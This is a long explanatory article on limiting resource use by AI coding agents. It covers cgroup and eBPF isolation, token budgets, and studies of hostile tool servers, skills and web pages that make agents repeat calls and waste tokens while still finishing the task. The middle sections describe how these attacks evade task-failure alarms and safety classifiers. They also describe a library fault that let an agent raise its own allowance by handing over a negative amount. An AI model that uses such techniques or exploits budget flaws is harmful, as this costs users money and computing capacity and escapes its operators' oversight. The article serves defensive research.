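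These results weaken the case that fixed limits are unworkable for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues argue that a limit set at peak use wastes over 90% of the memory and a limit set at average use kills the agent, but the 90% figure comes from the pydicom run. In Anthropic's experiment, even the strict rule disrupted fewer than 6% of tasks. However, its limits were set for each task, which an operator can't do when users bring unknown tasks.

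### A separate limit for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues built a prototype, also called AgentCgroup, that limits each command separately. A small wrapper intercepts every shell command, creates a temporary cgroup for it and removes the group when the command finishes. A `git status` can have a much lower limit than a test suite, and the kernel can slow or stop either without affecting the agent program. The wrapper works without changes to the agent, but it covers only commands that go through the shell, so a tool server that runs as a separate program needs its own cgroup.

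The prototype also runs its decision logic inside the kernel, using eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, checked programs into a running kernel. When memory runs short, the eBPF program delays memory requests from low-priority commands. If that isn't enough, it freezes those commands until the shortage passes. A frozen command can't take more memory but keeps what it already holds, so another command has to finish before the frozen one can continue.

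The argument for working in the kernel is speed. Memory in the study sometimes rose by 3 GB a second, and an ordinary monitoring program needs tens of milliseconds to notice and respond. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a program would miss the burst, but their bursts lasted one or two seconds, much longer than that response time. In 50 milliseconds, a command growing at 3 GB a second adds 150 MB, which a host could cover with some spare memory. The standard `memory.high` and `memory.max` limits also act inside the kernel, without eBPF. eBPF adds the ability to take account of other groups, for example by slowing one agent only when a more important one is short of memory.

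The third part of the design is communication with the agent. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to use much memory, and the wrapper sets `memory.high` accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or slows it beyond recovery, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output, giving the peak memory use and suggesting that the agent do less at once. The agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite, or two workers instead of sixteen. Without the message, the agent may see only that the process died and run the same command again.

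A host can provide this feedback without a special kernel, since ordinary cgroups record peak memory and the number of kills. The declarations need more care because an agent that has followed hostile instructions could declare high memory use for every command. A declaration should therefore adjust a command's limit only within a total that the agent can't change.

### How well AgentCgroup works

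The evidence for the prototype is thin. It comes from replaying the recorded memory use of three runs at 50 times the original speed, not from running live agents. One run was marked as high priority and the other two as low. Together the three needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks.

When three runs shared 1,100 MB of memory without isolation, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, though the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. The survival rate rose from 66% to 100%, a difference of one process. With 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority run's memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

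The experiment compared the eBPF program only with no isolation, so it doesn't show that the program does better than a plain `memory.high` limit on the two low-priority runs. The replayed memory peaks were also modest, at 421 MB or less each. Because a recording can't respond to an error message, the experiment couldn't test whether agents would switch to a method that uses fewer resources. Zheng and colleagues list the feedback among the things still to validate. The memory controls also relied on kernel patches that were still under review when the paper appeared.

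The measurements also cover only one agent program and one benchmark, and the projects the paper names are all written in Python. Compiling a large C++ project might use many cores and several gigabytes of memory for minutes instead of seconds. The conclusion that memory runs out before processor time is based on low average CPU use (13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM), so it may not hold for heavier work.

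### TideSand and the effect of slow commands

Results differed for heavier workloads. Nine months after AgentCgroup, *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of sharing one 64-core server among many agents. The tasks included AlgoTune, in which agents try to speed up numerical programs, and a set of scientific computing tasks. On the scientific tasks, a policy that kept admitting agents while measured use was below 80% kept the processor at 100% for about an hour. When the policy instead reserved each agent's full allocation, memory use never exceeded a fifth of the machine's total.

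Li and colleagues used a port of AgentCgroup as one baseline for their own system, TideSand. They measured tool-call fidelity, which they define as the share of tool calls that took less than 10% longer than on a machine with reserved resources. The port's fidelity was between 52% and 84%, which was 9–42% below TideSand's. Its throughput was within 11% of that of a simple policy that admits new agents whenever the machine has any measured capacity left and does not intervene afterward.

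This is weak evidence against AgentCgroup's design, because the port lacked most of it. The researchers couldn't create a cgroup for each command in the test system, so the port applied its limits to an agent's whole container. It ran as an ordinary control loop instead of an eBPF program in the kernel. The agents' decisions came from recordings, so they couldn't respond to feedback by choosing a command that needed fewer resources. The port simulated a response by raising a command's memory class after 30 seconds of throttling. The result does suggest that a coarse version, with one limit per container and a control loop outside the kernel, brings little benefit when processor time is the scarce resource.

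TideSand's results also show a drawback of slowing commands down. An agent on AlgoTune times each version of a program and keeps the fastest, so it may reject a good version that ran slowly only because other agents were using the same cores. When Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs on an overcommitted machine, the scores changed by an average of 77% (standard deviation 278%), compared with −4% (standard deviation 14%) under TideSand. A throttled test may also time out, and an ordinary coding agent could mistake this for a hang.

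TideSand avoids much of this by making commands wait before they start. A proxy between the agent and the model holds back any response that contains a heavy tool call until the machine has enough spare capacity, which looks to the agent like a slow model. TideSand completed 3.8–10 times as many tool calls per hour as a policy that reserved every agent's full allocation, at similar fidelity. These tests also replayed recorded agent runs, but the commands ran for real.

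A developer with two or three agents on one workstation can get part of the benefit with a queue that runs one heavy command at a time. The timeout for each command should start when the command does, so that time in the queue doesn't count toward it.

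## Tool servers that make an agent repeat calls and carry long results

An agent's host can use a cgroup or a queue to limit the commands that the agent starts locally, but it can't limit a tool server that runs on someone else's machine, as tool servers often do. The server sends the host only text, usually too little to exhaust its memory. This text can still be expensive, because the agent resends each result to the model with every later call.

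### How one result becomes 600,000 tokens

Suppose a tool returns a 20,000-token result, about 80 KB of English text, and the agent then makes 30 more calls to the model. Each call sends the result again as part of the history, so it adds 30 × 20,000 = 600,000 input tokens to the run. If the tool returned the same result just before the final call, it would add only 20,000.

The total grows much faster if every tool call returns that much. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the total input over *N* calls to the model as *NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2, where *P* is the number of tokens in the first prompt and *T* is the number in each tool result. With 31 calls and results of 20,000 tokens, the second term comes to 9.3 million tokens. The last call alone would carry 600,000 tokens of results, so unless the context window is very large, the host would have to compact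 or drop old results before then.

Zhang and colleagues use "persistent billable state" to mean tool output that stays in the history and is billed again. An agent needs some of this output to continue its work, so repeated charges also occur in sessions without an attack. The July 2026 version of MCP made individual requests stateless, but this doesn't prevent the repeated charges, because the host still assembles the conversation that it sends to the model.

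### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) lists OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million uncached input tokens and $0.25 per million cached ones.

At these prices, the 600,000 tokens cost $1.50 without caching. With caching, the first 20,000 cost 5 cents and the other 580,000 cost 14.5 cents, for a total of about 20 cents. That is 87% cheaper, but still about four times the price of reading the result once.

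This assumes that the cache works on every call. In 20 sessions with each of two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral served 58% of the input from its cache, which halved the cost. Groq served only 2% from its cache, which cut the cost by less than 1%.

Caching can save the provider even more computation than the discount suggests. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop's graphics processor (GPU) with a 65,536-token prompt. A request took 48.1 seconds without the cache and 0.21 seconds with it, and the computing cost fell by a factor of 237. Commercial providers' savings will differ because they run much larger models and store cached text for many customers.

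### How much a hostile tool server can add

Zhang and colleagues tested how a malicious or compromised tool server can exploit this mechanism. The server, which the user has already allowed the agent to call, returns plausible results in the correct format but adds extra text and a reason to call again. The attacker needs no access to the user's files or accounts. In some variants the results started small and grew later, and in others the server spread the calls over several tools.

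Across 243 runs on six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. This factor is so high partly because the first call was tiny, with a user request of only 2–10 tokens. If the complete first call had 100 tokens, the session would have used about 1.4 million input tokens. The median factor was between 24 and 55 for five of the six model families.

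At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. Of the 69 attack sessions with a list price, 51 cost more than 10 cents. Only nine ordinary sessions had a list price, so the comparison is rough.

Most of the increase seems to come from extra calls. When Zhang and colleagues compared attack and ordinary sessions with exactly four tool calls each, the attack sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more. An agent that stops early therefore avoids most of the increase. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns, and the average increase was a factor of 23. The variant that started with small results kept the same model running longer, and the average rose to 386.

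Deleting old tool results from the history would reduce the cost, but it can make the task fail. Zhang and colleagues used two providers to run 12 tasks designed to measure cost and 12 that depended on earlier results. They compared keeping old results in full, deleting them and replacing them with short summaries of the facts. Keeping them in full raised the average cost of the first type of task by 21–36%. When old results were deleted, only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on them succeeded with each provider. With summaries, 10 succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other.

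Lu and colleagues found a similar risk in synthetic agent transcripts, where deleting any single early observation reduced the success rate from 100% to 1% or less. Summaries are safer, but the experiment's summaries came from fixed rules applied to purpose-built tasks. Predicting which facts a later step needs is harder when a host handles arbitrary tool output.

### Repeated calls that still complete the task

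A tool server can also make the model write more. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues changed the descriptions and messages that ordinary tool servers give the model, but kept the function names and still followed MCP. The modified server holds back the real result until the agent has made several calls with long arguments, then returns it unchanged. An automated search refined the wording to increase the model's output without making the task fail.

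Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-DeepSeek-70B, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They chose requests that normally need a single tool from two tool-use benchmarks, 261 from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. The tests ran in a simulator, 25 requests at a time, on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Except for the energy figures, the ranges below cover all the models and both benchmarks.

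| Measure | Honest server | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens per request | 87–1,298 | 57,255–90,298 |
| Total energy, Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench | 5.6 Wh | 3,159 Wh |
| Peak use of the GPU's key-value cache | Typically below 1% | 35–74% |
| Speed of other requests, in tokens per second | 2,871–5,093 | 1,417–2,410 |
| Tasks completed | 84–100% | At least 76–96% |

The largest increase in output tokens was 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 for Mistral Large on BFCL. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in cost per request, but it isn't a ratio of actual bills. At GPT-5.4's output price of $15 per million tokens, the output would cost 86 cents instead of about a tenth of a cent. The full bill would also include input, since the long arguments stay in the history and the agent sends them again. The smallest increase in output was 66-fold, and energy use rose by a factor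 of roughly 100 to 560.

The key-value cache is GPU memory that holds intermediate results for conversations in progress. Its occupancy peaked at 35–74% with up to 25 attacked requests running at once, so a single attacked agent would presumably use much less. Ordinary requests that Zhou and colleagues ran alongside the attack slowed by 35–66%, or about half on average.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the long calls and also completed the task. The attack success rate was 2 percentage points below normal task completion for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, but 19 points below it for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. Some of the runs that didn't count may have completed the task without making the long calls, so these gaps are upper limits on the share of tasks that the attack caused to fail.

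### The attack in a running OpenClaw agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack in a working installation of OpenClaw. The attack used a malicious add-on skill that required several rounds of supposed verification before returning a harmless result. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported 6–7 times the usual token use. In the revised version, which covers three models and three attack strengths, input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. The table shows the median input tokens at the strongest setting.

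| Model | Ordinary request | Attack | Factor | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 205,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 101,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 250,000 |

Gemini has the highest factor because its ordinary requests used so few tokens. Claude processed more extra tokens, although its factor was only 5.1.

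None of the agents wrote close to the 57,000 tokens seen in the simulator. The highest output in any configuration was 5,333 tokens. OpenClaw gave the agents a shell, so they could write a short script to produce the long text. DeepSeek did this early on, and Gemini did it after writing some of the text itself. Most of the token use came from additional model calls, each of which resent OpenClaw's long prompt and the growing history. The prompt also includes the instructions of every enabled skill, so a skill can add tokens to each call without ever running.

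When the agent supplied text in the wrong form, the skill rejected it and required the same step again. Claude used many tokens on trial and error. At the strongest setting, it filled its context window, compacted the history and still didn't return the expected result. This failure cost about $1.01 at list prices, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request and $0.74–0.80 for requests under the weaker attacks, which Claude completed. The March version also recorded a failure that used about nine times the usual number of tokens.

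The dollar figures from Dong and colleagues don't account for caching, although more than 90% of the input at the strongest setting came from the providers' caches. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, input cost would still rise 16.4-fold for Gemini, 3.1-fold for Claude and 2.2-fold for DeepSeek. Caching lowers both the normal bill and the bill under attack, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the ratio between them.

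The factors also vary between runs. In one Gemini run that Dong and colleagues describe as representative, the strongest setting used 8.9 times the normal number of tokens, about half the median factor. That run made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than a normal run, and took 56 seconds longer.

The largest factors in the three studies, 14,293, 658 and 16, use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compare a whole session with its own first call. Zhou and colleagues compare output with the output of a very short task, and Dong and colleagues compare input with the input of a complete ordinary request in a real agent. The range from Dong and colleagues is probably the best guide for a coding agent, which also starts with a long prompt and can write scripts.

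### Why a limit on each response is not enough

Zhou and colleagues' simulator allowed at most 16,384 output tokens per response. The attack stayed within this limit by spreading its output over several responses. A request with the average output of 57,000 tokens needed at least four responses.

A limit on the size of each tool result also fails to limit the total across calls. If a host accepts a result of up to 10,000 tokens after each model call and includes all earlier results in the next call, 100 calls can process up to 49.5 million tokens of results. A context window of 200,000 tokens would cap that total at 20 million, but it wouldn't stop the agent from making another 100 calls.

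An attacker can also adapt to a limit on how much each call adds to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built a test sequence in which each call added 9,999 tokens, against a threshold of 10,000. The growth check never triggered, but a separate limit on total prompt size stopped the sequence at the third call.

Even a steep discount for old text wouldn't cap the total charge for a session. Lu and colleagues analyse a price that falls by a fixed proportion each time the agent resends the same token. If each round adds the same amount of text, the charge per call for the history levels off, but the session total keeps growing with the number of calls. The whole run therefore needs a ceiling that retries must not reset.

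Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public MCP repositories and found visible code for limiting tokens, request rates, calls or spending in only 71. The scan doesn't show how many agents are unprotected, because the host can also set limits. The host is in a better position to enforce a total, since it handles calls to all the tools in a session.

### Why alarms for failed tasks stay silent

All these attacks can leave the final answer correct, so an operator who watches only for errors or wrong answers may see nothing unusual. Monitors that look for dangerous content also rarely catch them. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour and had two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, review the full record of each run. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. A filter for unusual-looking text didn't help either, because the attack text stayed within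 the normal range for tool descriptions.

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OTora* that an attacker would want the task to succeed because a wrong action often makes the agent stop early or switch to a fallback, which ends the excess token use. In their attack, a web page gives the agent a hard problem to solve before it continues with its real task. This increased reasoning tokens by up to ten times while task accuracy stayed close to normal. The attacker controls only content that the agent reads, so an agent can be at risk even if none of its tool servers is malicious.

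A user might notice the extra calls or the delay, depending on the interface. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may replace them with brief progress messages. A scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill. The researchers recorded the extra activity but didn't test whether people noticed it.

An alarm can count tool calls instead, but its threshold has to fit the task, because legitimate work may also need many calls. Zhang and colleagues tried a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls, and it interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps each.

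### Load on the provider and load on the host

The energy, GPU memory and throughput figures in *Beyond Max Tokens* describe the machine that runs the model, which for most coding agents belongs to a provider. A large provider can spread requests over many machines and limit the rate of each account, so one runaway agent should affect other customers less than the attack did on the single server that Zhou and colleagues used, though they didn't test this on a commercial service. The user still has to wait and pay, and may use up a quota that others on the same account need.

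The load on the host is much smaller. The 9.3 million tokens in the earlier example amount to about 37 MB of text sent over the whole run, and the final history takes up about 2.4 MB. Luo and colleagues measured memory and disk use on the agent's own server, so their AgentDoS tool would give a very low resource score to a run that used millions of tokens but stored little there. Limits on memory and disk therefore wouldn't stop such a run, just as a token limit wouldn't stop a single command that fills the disk.

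The two kinds of load overlap when the model runs on the user's machine. Long conversations then take GPU memory from the user's other programs. Even with a hosted model, repeated calls can load the user's machine if the tool server runs there.

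## A token budget that retries cannot renew

A token limit does little to cap an agent's total use if the agent gets a new allowance each time it retries. Suppose a host allows 20,000 tokens for each attempt at a subtask. An attacker can make the attempt fail, for instance with a false timeout error, and the agent then gets another 20,000 tokens. The attacker can repeat this for as long as the host permits retries. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against both this attack and the oversized tool results described in the previous section. Each subtask gets one allowance, however often the agent retries it, and all recovery from failures draws on one small pool that nothing refills.

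### Limits that start afresh

Retries also waste tokens when nobody is attacking. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports and requests about agents that overspent or lacked a spending limit. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks. Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

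*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. A limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, if an outer program restarts an agent with a ten-turn limit whenever its answer isn't good enough, the agent gets another ten turns each time.

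A budget that is only shown to the model is weaker still. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a countdown of its remaining tokens, and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A new user message such as "Continue." starts a fresh budget, although the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context. Within a turn, the feature counts each piece of text once, so the 20,000-token result from the previous section would use 20,000 tokens of the budget even if the agent resent it 30 times.

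### One allowance per subtask

Chen and colleagues designed BA-Agent for managed services such as customer support. Before a run, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. To exchange an item, for example, the agent might have to identify the customer, find the order and make the exchange. The graph specifies the order of the subtasks, the tools for each and a test for completion. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add or rename subtasks to get more tokens.

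When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the application's own records and ignores any claim of success from the agent or a tool. If the records pass, the host issues a certificate valid only for this run and this graph, and the next subtask becomes available. The host also replaces the conversation with a short list of facts selected by fixed rules, so an oversized tool result doesn't carry over into later subtasks.

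The allowance is based on earlier runs without an attack, but it has to exceed the tokens those runs used because the host reserves enough for the longest permitted response before each call. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that each reserve 20,000 tokens and use 5,000. The subtask uses 15,000 tokens in total but needs an allowance of 30,000, because the third call can start only if 20,000 tokens remain after the first two have used 10,000.

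BA-Agent's estimator takes the most demanding subtask of each training task, finds the 95th percentile across tasks, and adjusts it according to the errors on tasks left out of the estimate. The allowance is 2% more than the larger of this figure and the first call's reservation. Since the estimate is a single number for each model and domain, easy subtasks get about as much as hard ones.

The adjustment rule is hard to reconcile with the data. It ranks the errors of *n* training tasks from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up. An incomplete task counts as an infinite error, and the calibration fails if the chosen error is infinite. With 58 banking tasks, the position is 57, so at most one task may be incomplete. Yet the agents completed only 45–50% of the banking tasks in the final test. Another domain has only three training tasks, but the rule calls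 for the fourth-ranked error. The researchers may have repeated tasks until they succeeded or made exceptions, but the paper reports results for both domains without explaining how they set the budgets.

### Reserving tokens before each call

Every model call and tool call passes through a gateway, a program under the host's control. For a model call, the gateway works in four steps:

1. It counts the input tokens, adds a safety margin and the maximum output length, and reserves the total from the subtask's account. If the account holds too little, the gateway refuses the call.
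2. It records the call and sends it. If the connection breaks and the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the gateway doesn't blindly send the call again.
3. It settles the account by charging the tokens actually used and returning the rest. Failed calls also count.
4. It checks the result before releasing it to the agent.

At every moment, the following equation holds:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *N* + *U* + *R*

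*H* is the cap for the whole run, *S* is settled use, *P* is the tokens reserved for calls in flight, *N* is the balance of the subtask accounts, *U* is the unallocated balance and *R* is the recovery pool. Each step only moves tokens between the last five terms, so *S* + *P* + *N* + *U* + *R* always equals *H*. No term can fall below zero, because the gateway refuses any reservation larger than the account's balance. Settled use therefore can't exceed the cap, provided no call uses more than its reservation.

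In this example, the cap is 100,000 tokens and the host keeps 10% for recovery.

| Step | Settled | In flight | Subtask account | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| The host grants a subtask 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The gateway reserves 8,000 for a call | 0 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The call uses 6,500 | 6,500 | 0 | 13,500 | 70,000 | 10,000 |

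If the next call must reserve 14,000 tokens, the gateway refuses it because only 13,500 remain. The subtask can't use the 70,000 unallocated tokens because it has already had its one grant. The refused call might have used only 7,000 tokens, so the guarantee sometimes stops work that would have fitted within the budget. The test settings made this more likely, because each call had to reserve about 16,000 tokens for output with one model and 32,000 with the other.

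A host can avoid such refusals by checking the total after each call, though the session may then run slightly over budget. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a session limit at Anthropic that works this way. The example session spent $0.12 against a $0.10 cap because the last request finished before the session paused. An overrun of one request is probably acceptable for most coding agents.

When several agents share a budget, checking the balance and reserving tokens must be a single operation. Otherwise two agents can both see 13,500 tokens left and each start a call of 8,000, which together exceed the balance. In Khan's test of this fault, an unprotected counter exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while a counter with a lock never did.

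A call can exceed its reservation if the provider bills for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, as Khan warns some do. This doesn't seem to apply to current Claude models, since Anthropic describes the output limit as a hard cap on generated tokens and advises leaving room in it for thinking. If a call exceeds its reservation, BA-Agent ends the run, but the provider has already charged for the tokens.

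### A recovery pool that nothing refills

If every refusal ended the task, an attacker could easily stop the agent's work. BA-Agent therefore allows recovery after an exhausted budget, a detected loop or a temporary fault such as a timeout. The tests allowed three attempts per run, shared by all subtasks. The host first checks which actions took effect, so the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. It then builds a new, shorter context from trusted records, leaving out any content it had withheld.

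The refused call of 14,000 tokens wouldn't fit in the recovery pool of 10,000 either. A new request with a shorter context might reserve 7,000 tokens and use 5,000. That would leave 5,000 for all later recoveries in the run combined, because a successful recovery doesn't refill the pool.

This subtask can use at most 30,000 tokens, its own 20,000 plus the whole pool. If each restart brought a new grant, four grants would use 80,000 of the 90,000 ordinary tokens and leave little for later subtasks. A single cap of 100,000 would also limit the total, but separate accounts keep one subtask from using up the tokens that the others need. An attacker can still cause failures until the recovery attempts run out, so the pool limits how many tokens an attack can use but doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds.

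### Detecting loops by lack of progress

A budget eventually stops a loop, but the host saves tokens by detecting the loop before the budget runs out. BA-Agent's gateway compares the arguments and results of recent calls and checks whether the calls changed the application's records. It freezes the subtask after too many identical calls, repeated errors or calls without progress. The paper doesn't give the thresholds.

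OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, publishes its thresholds for detecting loops, which include four identical actions with identical results, three repeats of an action that causes an error, and six cycles of alternating between two actions. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares only tool names and arguments, over the last 20 calls, and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check because step limits took effect too late.

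When checking a coding agent for loops, the results of its commands matter as much as the arguments. An agent that edits a file and reruns the same tests is making progress if fewer of them fail. Most of the runs that Zheng and colleagues measured contained at least three identical test commands in a row, so a check on arguments alone could interrupt ordinary debugging. But an exact comparison of results can miss real loops, because many test programs print the elapsed time, and an attacker can put a new number in each error message. Comparing the set of failing tests would be more reliable, but it would still misjudge an agent that reads 20 files to understand a bug, because that useful work doesn't change which tests fail.

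Agents often loop without an attack, and shortening their history makes loops more common. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. In the paper's tests on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls, the model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the host summarised older steps. Runs with loops also failed more often in all six models compared, though hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.

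Refusing the repeated calls didn't save tokens. When a blocker returned the earlier result instead of running the call again, the model still proposed repeats in about 70% of tasks and used slightly more tokens than before, because each refused proposal had already required a model call. This supports suspending the whole subtask, as BA-Agent does. Training the model to avoid its own loops worked better, cutting the loop rate to 6.1% and token use by almost half, but only developers who can retrain the model can do this.

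### Results on customer-service tasks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested BA-Agent on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Three are simple mock tasks, and the rest cover airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. The models were Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The only baseline, DAG-Agent, follows the same graph of subtasks but has no token budgets, certificates, gateway limits or recovery pool.

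One attack added as many as four 128 KiB messages to the conversation, another inserted up to 512 KiB of repetitive text into one tool result, and the third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors. The table shows average tokens per task, with each attack at its strongest.

| Condition | Model | Tokens, DAG-Agent | Tokens, BA-Agent | Task success, DAG-Agent | Task success, BA-Agent |
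|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Qwen | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| No attack | DeepSeek | 139,300 | 137,400 | 83% | 86% |
| Added messages | Qwen | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Large tool result | Qwen | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not given | 3 points below DAG-Agent |
| False timeouts | Qwen | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

With DeepSeek, BA-Agent cut token use under the large tool result from about 720,000 to 186,000. The savings under the other two attacks were again much smaller, about 14% for the added messages and 8% for the timeouts. BA-Agent had a lower success rate than DAG-Agent under all three attacks at full strength.

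The large saving may have little to do with the budget. BA-Agent also limits the size of each tool result, and that limit alone could stop most of a 512 KiB response. The experiment didn't test a size limit or a plain token cap separately, so it doesn't show how much the graph, the certificates and the subtask accounts add.

The attack closest to the original problem was also mild. Its four false timeouts raised DAG-Agent's token use by 22%, whereas the malicious skill in OpenClaw multiplied input by 2.7 to 16.4. An attacker who kept returning errors would better test a budget that retries can't renew.

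Without an attack, BA-Agent's token overhead was small. Total use rose by 0.2% with Qwen and fell by 1.4% with DeepSeek, and the largest increase in any domain was 9.1%. The paper doesn't report added delay or the rate of false interruptions, although avoiding false interruptions is one of its stated goals. The success rates are only indirect evidence of false interruptions, because a task that the host wrongly interrupted and then recovered would count as a success. The differences in success rate within each domain also involve few tasks. The drop from 69% to 64% on retail tasks with Qwen, for example, is two tasks out of 39.

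With Qwen, BA-Agent completed 55–64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21–31% without it, averaged over all attack strengths. Recovery used 19–39% of the pool. A strict budget with no recovery would save tokens, but an attacker could use it to make most tasks fail.

### How well the design suits programming

A customer-service host can look up whether an order has been cancelled. The nearest equivalent for a bug fix is a test suite, which the host would have to keep where the agent can't edit it. Many programming requests, such as finding out why a build is slow or making a module easier to read, have no such test.

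The subtasks are also hard to list in advance, because an agent often has to read the code to find out what needs changing. A host could use a coarse graph of subtasks, such as reproducing the bug, repairing it and running the tests. But most of the uncertainty would be in the repair, so that subtask would need a large allowance.

Splitting an existing budget is more flexible. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands work to another agent gives it part of its own allowance, so new subtasks can appear at any time without adding tokens to the total. The library has to reject negative amounts. Version 0.0.3 accepted them, which let an agent increase its own allowance by handing over a negative one, and version 0.0.4 fixed the fault.

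Estimating an allowance from earlier runs is harder for programming too. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real GitHub issues. The most expensive run of an issue typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but could use up to 30 times as many. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were too low on average. Longer projects need far more tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an average of 27.2 million per run on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks. That is about 150 times the average in the Qwen tests of BA-Agent.

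An allowance large enough for the runs that use the most tokens also lets an attacker waste many tokens on runs that need few. If a subtask normally uses a tenth of its allowance, an attack can increase its token use almost tenfold before the budget stops it. But a tighter cap may reduce accuracy less than expected. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate level of token use, and that the runs using the most tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

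Every model call also has to go through the gateway. On a company's server, the operator can keep the provider's access keys in the gateway. On a developer's laptop, the keys are often in a settings file or an environment variable, where a script that the agent runs can use them to call the model directly. The host would have to move the keys into the gateway and block other network routes to the provider. Even then, the ledger would not include calls that a remote tool server makes to a model on its own account.

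The ledger and the recovery pool don't depend on the fixed graph. A coding agent's host could set one token cap for the session, give sub-agents allowances from it and reserve a tenth for recovery. This version would lack the certificates and the estimates for each subtask, which are the parts that fit programming worst. Nobody has yet tested it against the attacks in the paper.

### What the ledger leaves out

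The ledger counts only tokens and counts them all equally. At the GPT-5.4 prices in the previous section, 100,000 tokens cost 2.5 cents if they are all cached input and $1.50 if they are all output, so an operator who wants to limit the bill needs a ledger in dollars.

BA-Agent sets separate limits on the size of tool results, the number of calls and the running time. In the tests, a run could make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls within 35 minutes, and each tool call could take up to two minutes. The ledger does not track memory or disk space, so a coding agent would still need the kernel limits and disk quotas described earlier.

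*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a ledger that also covers bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory. Reserving and settling suits bytes written and processor time, which a run uses up much as it does tokens. It suits memory less well, because a command frees its memory when it exits.

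## Codex's logs and the wear on users' disks

OpenAI's Codex gained a token budget in version 0.142.0, which *Codex CLI v0.142 Stable Release Guide* (2026) dates to 22 June 2026. The same release included the first fixes for a fault that a token budget wouldn't have stopped. Codex had been writing diagnostic logs so fast that it could use up a drive's warranted lifetime in about a year, even without an attacker or an unusual request.

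Eight days earlier, Rui Fan, a developer on the Apache Flink project, had opened issue #28224 on Codex's GitHub page. Fan's drive had received about 37 TB of writes in 21 days, and Fan identified Codex as the main source.

### What 37 TB in 21 days means

That is 1.76 TB a day, or about 20 MB a second. Over a year it would come to roughly 640 TB. Manufacturers of 1 TB consumer solid-state drives (SSDs) typically guarantee about 600 TB of writes, because flash memory wears out after a limited number of rewrites. At Fan's rate, a drive would reach that total in 341 days.

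The yearly figure is extrapolated from one machine that ran Codex around the clock. For eight hours of use a day, *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* (2026) estimates 213 TB a year. At that rate, a drive would take almost three years to reach the guarantee, and many drives keep working well beyond it. When the article appeared in late June, there was no public case of the fault destroying a drive.

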